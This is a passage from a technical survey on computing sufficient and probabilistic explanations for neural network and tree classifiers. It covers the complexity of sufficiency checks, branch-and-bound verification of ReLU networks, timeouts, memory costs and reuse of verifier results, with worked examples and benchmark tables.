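A model is monotone if changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the decision from 1 to 0. Sufficiency can still fail to be monotone for such a model, as it does for $x_1$ OR $x_2$, the example in which a single pass failed. But we can use the model's monotonicity to choose which features to free first. If the decision is 1, freeing a feature whose value is 0 never lowers the probability that the decision stays 1, so we can free all of these features. Freeing any of the remaining features, whose values are 1, never raises that probability, so among them sufficiency is monotone and one pass is enough. Arenas and colleagues proved that subset-minimal explanations can be found in polynomial time for monotone models on which counting takes polynomial time, such as monotone decision trees. This result doesn't generally cover monotone neural networks,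 because exact counting is already hard for a single neuron.

The other tractable case restricts how a tree reuses its features. For every node, the number of features that occur both below that node and elsewhere in the tree must not exceed a fixed constant. An algorithm can then work from the leaves to the root, treat the branches almost independently, and find even a smallest explanation in polynomial time.

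In *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) showed that the feature ranking used for strict explanations of linear models also works for probabilistic ones, so the algorithm only needs to find how many of the strongest supporting features to fix. Computing the probabilities exactly is #P-hard, but about 18,400 random inputs are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the number of features. An estimate may not show whether a probability very close to δ passes, so the algorithm replaces δ with a random threshold at most ε away, which makes such a near-tie unlikely. With high probability, it returns a smallest explanation for the new threshold, in time roughly proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$.

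This doesn't carry over to decision trees, where the probabilities are easy to compute. No ranking of a tree's features shows which ones to combine, and the obvious method is to try every set of a given size.

Sufficiency is also monotone for the global explanations of Bassan and colleagues, which average over many inputs. For the function $x_1$ OR $x_2$ at the input (0,1), the probability that the output stays the same is 3/4 with no feature fixed, 1/2 with feature 1 fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Averaged over all four inputs, these probabilities are 5/8, 3/4 and 1. The average rises when feature 1 is fixed because the probability falls by 1/4 for (0,1) but rises by 1/4 for each of the other three inputs.

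Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, object that the fast algorithms for neural networks rely on a fixed dataset that covers a negligible part of a high-dimensional input space, so the result may miss interactions between features. Their method covers the whole space when the features are independent and discrete. It finds a nearly optimal set of at most $k$ features in time that grows exponentially with $k$ but only polynomially with the total number of features.

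### Shorter explanations and their cost

The main argument for the probabilistic definition is that strict explanations are often too long to be useful. Koriche and Bounia cite psychological research finding that people can typically handle only four or five interacting variables at once. Subercaseaux and colleagues give the extreme example of a linear model with 1,000 binary features. The first has weight 1,000, the others have weight 1, and the decision is 1 if the weighted sum reaches 1,250. When all features are 1, every subset-minimal strict explanation contains the first feature and 250 of the others, which can be chosen in more than $10^{240}$ ways. Fixing only the first feature preserves the decision with probability above 0.999999.

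Izza and colleagues measured the difference on trained random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees, and trained binarized neural networks, whose weights and hidden activations can take only two values. The table shows average lengths and times for some of their datasets.

| Model and data | δ | Strict explanation | Probabilistic explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, German credit | 0.95 | 12.3 features, 0.36 s | 3.2 features, 5.4 s |
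| Random forest, ionosphere | 0.95 | 21.5 features, 0.06 s | 2.9 features, 6.6 s |
| Random forest, parity | 0.95 | 6.8 features, 0.23 s | 6.4 features, 0.38 s |
| Binarized network, digits 2 and 6 | 0.99 | 18.6 pixels, 0.47 s | 12.0 pixels, 28 s |
| Binarized network, digits 0 and 8 | 0.99 | 28.8 pixels, 0.51 s | 10.1 pixels, 345 s |

The explanations became much shorter except on tasks like parity, where changing any relevant feature flips the correct answer. But the weaker guarantee took longer to compute, because a strict check can stop at the first counterexample, whereas a probabilistic check has to estimate how common counterexamples are. Izza and colleagues estimated this by sampling for the forests and by using a solver that approximates the number of solutions for the networks. With the solver, 11 of the 100 runs on the digits 0 and 8 timed out.

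These times are for local minimality only. On the digits 0 and 8, the search started from a strict explanation of about 29 pixels, so each check took roughly 12 seconds. At that rate, testing all 1,023 proper subsets of a ten-pixel explanation would take more than three hours per image. For the networks, Izza and colleagues compared lengths only with strict explanations, so we don't know how many of the short explanations were subset-minimal.

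The other argument is that the strict definition is unrealistic, because a single odd input can disqualify a set even if no such input would ever occur. Subercaseaux and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who learns that 95% of applicants who share a few features with her would also be refused. She would hardly care if the true figure were 94.9997%. But the percentage describes real applicants only if the random inputs resemble them. Uniform sampling gives equal weight to combinations of features that no applicant has, and on images it fills the free pixels with noise. Bassan, Eliav and Gur raise the same problem for baseline values, since a mixture of original and replaced features may be unlike anything in the training data, and the network's decision on it can be misleading.

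## Why a single sufficiency check is expensive

Deletion makes one check per feature, so its running time depends on how long each check takes. That time varies widely, largely because of the network's ReLUs, units that return 0 for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Checks become slow when many ReLUs can switch between these two behaviours as the free features vary.

### Finding a counterexample and ruling one out

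For a ReLU network, checking sufficiency is coNP-complete, while the opposite question, whether a counterexample exists, is NP-complete. Papers often don't distinguish the two. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) calls verifying sufficiency NP-complete. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) correctly calls verification NP-complete, because it defines verification as the search for an input that violates the property.

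Barceló and colleagues prove that checking sufficiency is hard by building logic gates out of ReLUs, for inputs that are 0 or 1. The unit max(0, 1 − x) computes NOT x. The unit max(0, x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) computes AND, since the sum exceeds n − 1 only if every input is 1. Together these gates can express any logical formula. Suppose a formula is false when all its variables are 0, and we want to explain the corresponding network's decision on the all-zeros input. The empty set of features is sufficient exactly when no assignment makes the formula true. A fast sufficiency check would therefore solve the NP-complete problem of whether a formula can be true.

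A single run of the network confirms a counterexample, whereas a proof of sufficiency has to cover every altered input. Unless NP = coNP, some sufficient sets have no short proof. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring rule that reflects this difference. When two tools disagree in this annual competition for network verifiers, the organizers accept a claimed violation exactly when the tool claiming it supplies a valid counterexample.

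### How branch-and-bound works

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. The margin is the score of the original decision minus the highest other score, so a candidate is sufficient if the margin stays positive for every altered input. A verifier bounds the smallest margin from above and below. It tests altered inputs, and any input with a negative margin is a counterexample. It also computes a lower bound, a number the margin cannot fall below. If this bound is positive, the candidate is sufficient.

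The simplest bounds are intervals. Bassan and colleagues give an example with three features and the input (0,1,1), in which features 2 and 3 are fixed and feature 1 can vary between 0 and 1. One neuron computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, so its value lies between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through to the output gives a score of 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. Class 2 always scores higher, so features 2 and 3 are sufficient. This check is easy because all the weights are positive, so every ReLU receives a positive input and passes it on unchanged.

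A ReLU is unstable if its input is negative for some altered network inputs and positive for others. The verifier replaces an unstable ReLU with a linear relaxation, a pair of straight lines that bound its output from above and below. If the ReLU's input ranges from l to u, the upper line connects the points (l, 0) and (u, u).

Suppose that two features, x₁ and x₂, can each vary between −1 and 1, and that the margin is

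$$2.5-\max(0,\;x_1+x_2)-\max(0,\;x_1-x_2).$$

The two ReLU terms, A and B, never sum to more than 2, so the smallest margin is 0.5 and the candidate is sufficient. Interval bounds cannot prove this because they show only that A and B are each at most 2, which gives a lower bound of −1.5 on the margin. The linear relaxation gives A ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and B ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. In the sum, x₂ cancels, so A + B ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3 and the margin is at least −0.5. This bound is tighter but still negative, and no counterexample exists, so the verifier has to split the problem. It picks an unstable ReLU and handles two cases separately, "on" when the input is at least 0 and "off" when it is negative.

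| Case | Upper bound on A + B | Lower bound on margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | x₁ + 2 ≤ 3 | −0.5 | split on A |
| A off | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2 | 0.5 | proved |
| A on | (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 3 | −0.5 | split on B |
| A on, B on | 2x₁ ≤ 2 | 0.5 | proved |
| A on, B off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 | 0.5 | proved |

This procedure, called branch-and-bound, ends when every remaining case has a positive bound or when it finds a counterexample. It is complete because once every ReLU in a case is fixed as on or off, the network is linear there and a linear program can solve the case exactly.

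With u unstable ReLUs, there are up to 2ᵘ final cases. Twenty unstable ReLUs can give about a million cases, and a hundred can give about 10³⁰. The verifier usually needs fewer. In the example, it needed three cases instead of four because "A off" required no further split. Fixing one ReLU can also determine others, as Elsaleh and colleagues note, because the tighter bounds may leave them only one possible piece. The search can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, but proving sufficiency requires dealing with every case.

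Parallel hardware helps only to a limited extent. The verifier that De Palma and colleagues used processes up to 2,000 cases at a time on a graphics processor. In the worst case, each additional unstable ReLU doubles the number of cases, so processing 2,000 (roughly 2¹¹) at once makes up for only about 11 more unstable ReLUs.

A verifier can also split the ranges of the input features. This works well when there are few features, but halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image once would give 2⁷⁸⁴ cases. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

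### Why freeing more features makes proofs harder

Freeing a feature widens the range of values that each ReLU connected to it can receive. In the first layer, we can calculate this range exactly. Let z₀ be a ReLU's input before any feature changes, let wᵢ be the weight of feature i, and let each free feature vary by at most ε. The ReLU's input then ranges over

$$z_0 \pm \varepsilon \sum_{i\ \text{free}} |w_i|.$$

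If z₀ is 0.6, ε is 0.25 and all weights are 1, freeing two features gives a range from 0.1 to 1.1, so the ReLU is always on and needs no split. Freeing a third feature widens the range to between −0.15 and 1.35, which makes the ReLU unstable. Freeing more features cannot make it stable again.

Wider ranges also loosen the relaxation of ReLUs that were already unstable. For an input range from l to u, the upper line lies −lu/(u − l) above the true output when the input is 0. If the range is −r to r, this error is r/2, so doubling the range doubles the error. Later layers multiply these errors by their weights and add new errors, which can further widen the calculated ranges in those layers.

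In the two-feature example, if x₂ is fixed at 0, both ReLUs receive x₁, which lies between −1 and 1. The relaxation gives A + B ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2, so the first bound proves that the margin is at least 0.5. With both features free, the smallest margin is the same, but the proof takes five bounds instead of one.

Counterexamples, however, become easier to find as more features are freed, because more altered inputs are allowed. The hardest checks tend to lie in between, where the smallest margin is close to zero. Proving that a slightly positive margin is positive requires a very accurate bound, and when the margin is slightly negative, the counterexamples may occupy a tiny part of the domain. Deletion moves towards these hard checks because it keeps freeing features until freeing any more would let the decision flip.

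Rounding can also affect the answer when the margin is that small. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but the networks run with limited precision. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly within the permitted inputs, and the organizers rerun it in a fixed software environment. If the output satisfies the constraints only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that reports a proof.

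### How training for robustness helps

The number of ReLUs is only a rough guide to how hard a check is. De Palma and colleagues explained traffic-sign decisions by two ordinary networks with 20 and 100 ReLUs. Explanations for the larger network averaged 287 pixels, compared with 352 for the smaller one, even though each free pixel could vary twice as much. They conclude that the larger network seems more robust. The average times were similar, at 30 and 26 seconds.

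Certified training aims for this robustness directly by calculating bounds like those above and adjusting the weights to improve them. The resulting networks tend to have larger margins and fewer unstable ReLUs, so more checks succeed with few or no splits.

The benefit is greatest for changes up to the size used in training, but explanations usually need a larger ε, because they may be empty when ε is small. De Palma and colleagues trained for changes of 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. For their largest network, they computed explanations at 0.25 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, so the free pixels in CIFAR-10 could vary eight times as much as in training.

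### What a timeout does to the guarantee

A check can take exponentially long, so verifiers use a time limit. In the breast cancer example, the features whose checks timed out stayed fixed, which kept the explanation sufficient but left its minimality unproved. Proving minimality requires finding, for each retained feature, a counterexample that changes only that feature and the free features. If an explanation has 100 features and the run found counterexamples for only 60 of them, the other 40 may be unnecessary.

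Retrying the check at the end of the run might not help, because more features are usually free by then and the verifier has to prove a stronger claim. If the feature is necessary, though, a counterexample may be easier to find at that point, and it would settle the question.

Timeouts also make the result depend on the computer. With a complete verifier and unlimited time, the explanation that the deletion algorithm returns depends only on the traversal order. With a time limit, a faster machine may free features that a slower one has to keep for the same network and image.

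### Results for a network with 230,000 ReLUs

De Palma and colleagues used their algorithm FaVeX on a single graphics processor to compute standard sufficient explanations for four networks of very different sizes. The two small networks had ordinary training, and the two large ones had certified training.

| ReLUs (approx.) | Dataset and ε | Images | Average explanation | Average time per image |
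|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | MNIST, 0.1 | 100 | 71 pixels | 21 s |
| 100 | MNIST, 0.2 | 100 | 83 pixels | 48 s |
| 25,000 | MNIST, 0.25 | 10 | 248 pixels | 2,690 s |
| 25,000 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 10 | 461 pixels | 8,984 s |
| 230,000 | MNIST, 0.25 | 3 | 452 pixels | 14,318 s |
| 230,000 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 3 | 731 pixels | 25,487 s |

The verifier found no counterexamples on the two large networks, so every pixel in those explanations is there because its check was inconclusive. Computing an explanation for the 230,000-ReLU network took about four hours per MNIST image and seven per CIFAR-10 image, and the explanations contained 58% and 71% of the pixels, respectively. These explanations are sufficient, but the runs did not show that any particular pixel is necessary. De Palma and colleagues consider an MNIST explanation of this kind too coarse to be meaningful.

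We can't tell from these runs how much of the explanation's size is due to the network and how much to the verifier. The decisions may depend on hundreds of pixels, or the verifier may be failing to prove that many of those pixels can vary without changing the decision. The averages are also rough, since they come from only three images per dataset.

Each check on the large networks had a time limit of 60 seconds. An average MNIST image had 452 inconclusive checks, which would have taken 27,120 seconds if they had all run to the limit, almost twice the actual total. On CIFAR-10, 731 such checks would have taken 43,860 seconds, but the actual total was 25,487. The inconclusive checks therefore lasted at most about 32 seconds on average for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10. Many must have ended before the limit, and more time would not necessarily have settled those.

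The lack of counterexamples comes partly from the deletion procedure. When a feature's check times out, the procedure fixes that feature again, so the set of free features stops growing. The next check then covers a domain of about the same size, where a counterexample may be just as hard to find. Verifier-optimal explanations, a weaker kind that lets these undecided features vary, produced hundreds of counterexamples per image on the same network.

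Earlier work computed provably minimal explanations for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. The largest network in the table has several thousand times as many. The limit for minimal explanations probably lies between 100 and 25,000 ReLUs under these conditions, but the experiments don't show exactly where, because ε and the training method changed along with the network size.

### What current verifiers attempt

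Verifiers now attempt single checks on networks much larger than those for which provably minimal explanations have been computed. Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, came second using similar techniques. The table lists some of the image classifiers that Ladner and colleagues describe.

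| Images | Network | Parameters | Time limit per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | two residual networks, 17 and 19 convolutional layers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s |
| TinyImageNet | residual network, 17 convolutional layers | 3.6 million | 100 s |
| CIFAR-10 | two vision transformers, 2 and 3 layers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 138 million | 20 min on average |

The tools attempted checks on these networks but did not necessarily solve them all. Network size can also be misleading. VGG-16 is by far the largest, but some of its checks let only a single pixel vary. The vision transformers are deliberately small and classify only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their checks cover changes of at most 1/255 per pixel, compared with 16/255 in the largest CIFAR-10 explanations by De Palma and colleagues.

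The vision-transformer checks are also harder than a random sample would be, because the benchmark's designers removed images for which an attack found a counterexample or a simple linear bound gave a proof. This left mostly difficult cases that neither method settled. Still, linear bounds can do well on their own. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits, came ninth, ahead of some tools that use branch-and-bound, though several of those tools did not attempt every benchmark, as SuperSimple did.

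An explanation needs many such checks. If deletion treated each pixel of a CIFAR-100 image as one feature and every check used the full 100 seconds, one explanation would take 28 hours. VGG-16 takes images with 50,176 pixels, so at 20 minutes per pixel, one explanation would take almost two years.

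## What fills the memory, and the cost of explaining a whole dataset

A check can also fail because the computer runs out of memory, sometimes before the time limit. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports that the verifier α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on MNIST networks before reaching its limit of 120 seconds per check. The networks were trained for changes of 0.1 per pixel, but the checks allowed 0.15. Explanations usually need a larger ε than training does, so they face the same risk. A feature whose check runs out of memory has to stay fixed, as it does after a timeout.

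### Compiling the model into a diagram

Compiling a classifier into a decision diagram, as Shih, Choi and Darwiche did, makes later checks fast. Each node branches on the value of one feature, and each path ends in a decision. To check a candidate, a program follows the matching branch at every fixed feature and both branches at every free one. The candidate is sufficient if all these paths end in the original decision. The program visits each node at most once, so a check takes time proportional to the size of the diagram.

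The majority vote over 21 features has a small diagram. Each node records only how many ones and zeros have come up so far, and the decision is known once either count reaches 11. That gives 11 × 11 = 121 nodes for about two million possible inputs.

This works because all the weights are equal, so many different inputs lead to the same count. With arbitrary weights, far fewer inputs lead to the same sum. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives an upper bound on the order of $2^{n/2}$ nodes for a single neuron with $n$ binary inputs, or about $10^{118}$ for 784 inputs. If the weights and the threshold are integers, the bound falls to the order of $nW$, where $W$ is the sum of their absolute values. With 784 weights between −100 and 100 and a small threshold, that is at most about 61 million nodes. Scaling and truncating the weights makes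 any neuron fit this case, which extended the method from dozens of features to hundreds. The diagram then represents the rounded neuron, so proofs based on it apply to the rounded network.

For a whole network, the program has to combine the neurons' diagrams. Combining two diagrams with $s$ and $t$ nodes can take time proportional to $s \times t$, and repeated combinations can make the result exponentially large. *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers* (2023) reports that, in the worst case, the time to build a diagram from a logical formula grows exponentially with the formula's tree-width, a measure of how densely its variables are connected. The method of Shi and colleagues also requires neurons that output only 0 or 1, which excludes ReLU networks.

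### Encoding the network for a solver

A solver needs only a list of constraints, which grows much more slowly than a diagram. In the integer-programming version Ignatiev and colleagues used, each ReLU adds three variables: its output $y$, a number $s$ for how far its input is below zero, and a 0/1 switch $z$. One equation sets the ReLU's input equal to $y - s$, and the switch forces either $y$ or $s$ to be zero. If the input is −0.4, then $y = 0$, $s = 0.4$ and $z = 1$.

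Each hidden ReLU neuron adds three variables to the encoding, so 20 neurons add 60 and 230,000 would add 690,000. The equations also contain one coefficient per connection between neurons, so the encoding grows in proportion to the network. The solver can use far more memory than the encoding does, because it creates additional cases as it searches.

Ignatiev and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop with a 4 GB memory limit. The solvers for general logical formulas didn't explain a single MNIST image within an hour, and neither type of solver found a smallest explanation for one. The paper reports these failures only in terms of time, so we can't tell how close the runs came to the memory limit.

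### Coefficients of linear relaxations

A linear relaxation bounds each neuron by a linear function of an earlier layer, with one coefficient for every pair of neurons across the two layers. For two layers of 65,536 neurons, that makes 4.29 billion coefficients, or 17.2 GB at four bytes each. The upper and lower bounds can each need a matrix of this size.

Convolutional layers need much less memory because each neuron depends only on a small patch of the previous layer. Suppose the 65,536 neurons form 64 channels of 32 × 32 positions, and the filters cover 3 × 3 positions. Each neuron then has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 inputs, and all positions share the same filter weights. The table shows the resulting memory use (our arithmetic, ignoring the edges of the image).

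| What the verifier stores | Numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Dense matrix between the two layers | 4.29 billion | 17.2 GB |
| Non-zero coefficients back through five convolutions | 507 million | 2.0 GB |
| Non-zero coefficients back through one convolution | 37.7 million | 151 MB |
| The filter weights alone | 36,864 | 147 kB |
| Dense coefficients for nine output margins only | 589,824 | 2.4 MB |

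The saving shrinks as the verifier works back through more layers, because each neuron then depends on a wider patch. The saving also requires suitable software. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) reports that graphics processors had no efficient operation for multiplying two convolutions into one matrix. Existing programs either wrote out at least one of the layers in full or used sparse matrices, which store only the non-zero entries and their positions.

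The last row of the table shows an approach that needs less memory and time. The large matrices come from calculating the range of every neuron in the inner layers. The 2019 paper uses simple intervals for those ranges and works backwards only from the output. A classifier with ten classes has only nine margins to bound, so the matrix that starts at the output has nine rows. For a network with $L$ layers of width $n$ and $k$ outputs, the full method takes about $Ln$ times as long as an ordinary run, while the shortcut takes about $k$ times as long. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) describes a compromise that goes back at most a chosen number of layers for each bound. Both the shortcut and the compromise give looser bounds, which can leave more checks undecided or require more splits.

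Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured the memory used to verify a network with 4,096 input values and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. That layer's weights take about 4 GB, but memory use peaked at 26.8 GB. The calculation bounded the output for a batch of 2,048 inputs at once, and each array that stores one number per neuron for every input in the batch takes another 2.1 GB. A smaller batch would shrink these arrays in proportion, but the verifier would need more rounds to process the same inputs.

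They then split the work between two graphics processors in two ways. The first divided both the weights and the coefficients, which halved peak memory to 13.5 GB per processor. To limit communication, this version used intervals for some inner layers, which loosened the bounds by 2.5 to 5.6 on networks with four layers of 256 neurons and by up to 792 on networks with six. The bounds were still valid, but bounds that loose are unlikely to prove a margin positive. The second version divided only the weights and reassembled each layer's weights just before using them. It gave exactly the same bounds as a single processor and reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks, but the processors had to exchange weights at every layer.

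### Open cases of branch-and-bound

Once a verifier starts splitting, it needs separate data for each case it works on. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran branch-and-bound, most of the memory went to the slopes of the relaxation's lower lines, which the verifier adjusts to tighten the bounds, and the weights were no longer the main problem. De Palma and colleagues allow 2,000 parallel cases. At that limit, storing one number per ReLU for each case would take 1.8 GB for their network with 230,000 ReLUs. They allocated 20 GB of main memory to each experiment, but for the large networks they report only times and explanation sizes, not memory use.

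Cases waiting to be processed also take up memory, and the amount depends on what the program stores for each one. Upper and lower bounds for all 230,000 ReLUs take 1.8 MB per case, or 1.8 TB for a million cases. A list of 30 splits takes about 120 bytes, or 120 MB for a million, but the program then has to recompute everything else. De Palma and colleagues calculate the ReLUs' ranges once, before any splitting, and use them in every case. This saves memory and time, but the ranges don't tighten after a split, so the verifier may need more cases.

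Memory use also depends on the order of the search. Suppose the search goes 20 splits deep. If the verifier splits every case at one level before moving to the next, it can have over a million open cases. If it always continues with the newest case, it leaves at most one case waiting per level, or about 20, but 20 cases make poor use of a graphics processor that can handle 2,000. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* points out that a limit on the number of cases doesn't strictly limit memory, since other data also take up space. It also acknowledges that more memory or different settings might have let its failed α,β-CROWN runs finish.

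To prove sufficiency, a verifier must keep every open case in memory, because any of them might contain a counterexample. Records of finished cases only save time in later checks, so De Palma and colleagues discard them when too many accumulate.

### Sets stored during enumeration

Deletion stores only which features are currently free, which takes 98 bytes for 784 pixels. The loop that searches for a smallest explanation stores every flipping set it finds. A million such sets would take about 98 MB for MNIST, so the search may well run out of time before it runs out of memory. Ignatiev and colleagues report only timeouts for this search as well.

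In the worst case, however, the list of flipping sets can exceed any computer's memory. For the majority vote over 41 features, the loop needs 269 billion flipping sets to prove that no smaller explanation exists, which would take 1.6 TB at six bytes each. If the program discards some of them to save space, any sufficient set it finds is still a smallest explanation, because every explanation must also intersect the remaining sets. But the loop may propose candidates that have already failed, and it might never finish.

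Sometimes a program can store just the shorter of two lists, the subset-minimal explanations or the minimal flipping sets. For the median decision of the Lending trees, the 459 trillion subset-minimal explanations would take about 65 million GB at one bit per feature, while the 157 minimal flipping sets take 22 kB. The program can generate individual explanations from the flipping sets when someone needs them.

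### Explaining every input in a dataset

A proof for one image does not apply to the next, because the pixel values are different. This changes the perturbation domain, and other ReLUs may be unstable. A solver can reuse its encoding of the network and change only the fixed values, but it has to search again.

De Palma and colleagues report average times per image for their large networks. The table shows these times multiplied by 10,000, the number of images in each of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets. Most rows are for verifier-optimal explanations, which let undecided features vary.

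| ReLUs (approx.) | Dataset | Explanation | Time per image | 10,000 images on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | MNIST | verifier-optimal | 613 s | 71 days |
| 25,000 | CIFAR-10 | verifier-optimal | 1,151 s | 133 days |
| 230,000 | MNIST | verifier-optimal | 4,447 s | 515 days |
| 230,000 | CIFAR-10 | verifier-optimal | 6,533 s | 756 days |
| 230,000 | CIFAR-10 | standard | 25,487 s | 2,950 days |

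The last column is only a rough projection from averages over three images for the larger network and ten for the smaller one. Running times also vary between experiments. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, measured 700 seconds per MNIST image for VeriX, four times the average in the original VeriX paper. Each image can be explained separately, so 756 graphics processors could finish the 756-day job in about a day, but the total computation would be the same.

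Explaining every row of a small tabular dataset is feasible. Ignatiev and colleagues allowed 1,800 seconds for each of 12 datasets with 164 to 691 rows. Deletion with the integer-programming solver explained every row of all 12 within that limit. The search for smallest explanations finished on nine.

Compilation is more useful for explaining a whole dataset than a single decision, because a program builds the diagram once and can use it for every input. For the majority vote over 21 features, an explanation takes 21 checks of at most 121 nodes each, or at most about 2,500 node visits. The diagram still has to fit in memory, which rules out compilation for most large networks.

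### More features per input

Larger inputs can require more checks and make each check slower. Wang and colleagues enlarged MNIST images from 784 to 6,084 pixels and kept the hidden layers the same. Their method ranks the pixels, then uses binary search to find how many of the top-ranked ones can vary together without the network scoring one particular wrong class above the correct one. This guarantee differs from a sufficient explanation, but it also requires a verifier. With the faster of two solvers, the time rose from about 2 to about 15 seconds.

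The binary search needs about 10 checks for 784 pixels and 13 for 6,084. The extra checks explain little of the increase in running time, so each check must have become roughly six times slower. Deletion would need almost eight times as many checks for the larger input. If each of its checks also became six times slower, a run would take about 45 times as long.

### Models that store their training data

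A neural network doesn't get bigger when it trains on more examples, so the size of the training set doesn't directly affect the cost of a check. This is different for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores all its training examples and gives each input the class of the closest one. A counterexample is then an altered input $x'$ that is at least as close to some example $b$ of another class as to every example $a$ of the original class. With the usual straight-line distance, the condition for each pair of examples is

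$$\lVert x'-b\rVert^2\le\lVert x'-a\rVert^2\iff 2(a-b)\cdot x'\le\lVert a\rVert^2-\lVert b\rVert^2.$$

The squared terms in $x'$ cancel, so the condition is linear. For continuous features that vary within fixed ranges, a linear program can decide whether a given $b$ leads to a counterexample. Each check takes polynomial time but can still involve a lot of computation. MNIST has 60,000 training images, about 6,000 per digit. Proving one candidate sufficient this way means ruling out about 54,000 images of other digits, each with a linear program that has about 6,000 of these inequalities. With 784 checks, a single explanation could require up to 42 million linear programs, although simple distance bounds could rule out many images without one. Doubling the training set doubles both the number of programs and the number of inequalities in each. If the classifier takes a vote among several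 neighbours, the check also has to consider which examples could form the majority.

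## Why work on one candidate rarely carries over to the next

Most verifiers start each check in a deletion run from scratch, even though successive checks are almost the same problem. Most of what a verifier computes in one check remains valid in the next only if no additional features are free, but deletion frees more features after every success.

### What remains valid

A check can produce several kinds of results besides its final answer. One is a dead end, a combination of ReLU pieces that the verifier has shown contains no counterexample.

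| Result of a check | Candidates for which it remains valid |
|---|---|
| Counterexample | all that fix none of the features it changed |
| Proof of sufficiency | all that fix the same features, with or without others |
| Dead end | all that fix the same features, with or without others |
| Range of a ReLU's input | all that fix the same features, with or without others |

The verifier's proofs, dead ends and ranges hold for every altered input in the domain. They stay true when another feature is fixed, because that only removes inputs. Freeing another feature adds inputs that the verifier hasn't examined, so the earlier results may no longer hold.

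A counterexample is a single input, and it refutes every candidate in which all the features it changes are free. If it changes $d$ of $n$ features, it rules out $2^{n-d}$ candidates. The loop that searches for a smallest explanation relies on this, but deletion cannot. Suppose deletion frees feature $i$ and the verifier finds a counterexample. That counterexample must change feature $i$, since otherwise it would have refuted the previous candidate, which the verifier had proved sufficient. This proves that feature $i$ is necessary, so deletion fixes it in every later candidate, and the counterexample cannot refute any of them.

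In the example $x_1$ OR ($x_2$ AND $x_3$) with the order 1, 2, 3, the counterexample (0,0,1) shows that feature 2 must stay fixed. The next candidate therefore fixes feature 2 at 1, but this counterexample sets it to 0, so the verifier has to find a new one, (0,1,0).

Dead ends don't help with the next check either. The earlier example of branch-and-bound had two features that varied between −1 and 1. Add a third feature, whose original value is 0, so that the margin becomes

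$$2.5-\max(0,\;x_1+x_2)-\max(0,\;x_1-x_2)-x_3.$$

When $x_3$ is fixed at 0, this is the old problem, and the verifier proves it in three cases: the first ReLU off, both on, and the first on with the second off. The margin is at least 0.5 in each case, so none contains a counterexample. If $x_3$ can also vary between −1 and 1, all three cases contain counterexamples. For example, the input (0.9, −1, 1) has the first ReLU off and a margin of −0.4. A verifier that still ruled out the three cases would wrongly report that the candidate is sufficient.

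Dead ends do carry over in the opposite direction, from more free features to fewer. With all three features free, the combination of both ReLUs off is a dead end because the margin there is $2.5-x_3$, which is at least 1.5. It is still a dead end if $x_3$ is fixed.

The verifier could reuse dead ends in a search that starts with all features free and fixes them one by one, because each domain would lie inside the previous one. But the first sufficient set this search finds can contain many unnecessary features. Its early checks also cover very large domains, where the verifier would probably find a counterexample before recording many dead ends.

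### Why separate successes cannot be combined

Another way to save work would be to test every feature on its own, in parallel, and then free all those that passed. As the OR example showed, this isn't sound, because features can have a joint effect. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 0 in the original input, each can rise to 1, and the margin is

$$1-2\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-1).$$

If only one of the two features varies, their sum never exceeds 1, so the ReLU stays at 0 and the margin stays at 1. Neither feature seems to have any effect on its own. But if both rise to 1, the margin falls to −1 and the decision flips.

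The two separate proofs cover two edges of a square, $x_2=0$ and $x_1=0$. Freeing both features allows any point in the square, and the counterexample is at the corner that neither edge touches. The exact smallest margins from the separate checks wouldn't help, since both are 1. A sound test has to bound the effect of freeing the features together, as the batch certificates of Boumazouza and colleagues do.

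Boumazouza and colleagues point out, however, that separate failures can be combined. If freeing feature $i$ in addition to the current free set allows a counterexample, it will still do so after more features are freed. If the same is true of feature $j$, both can be fixed at once.

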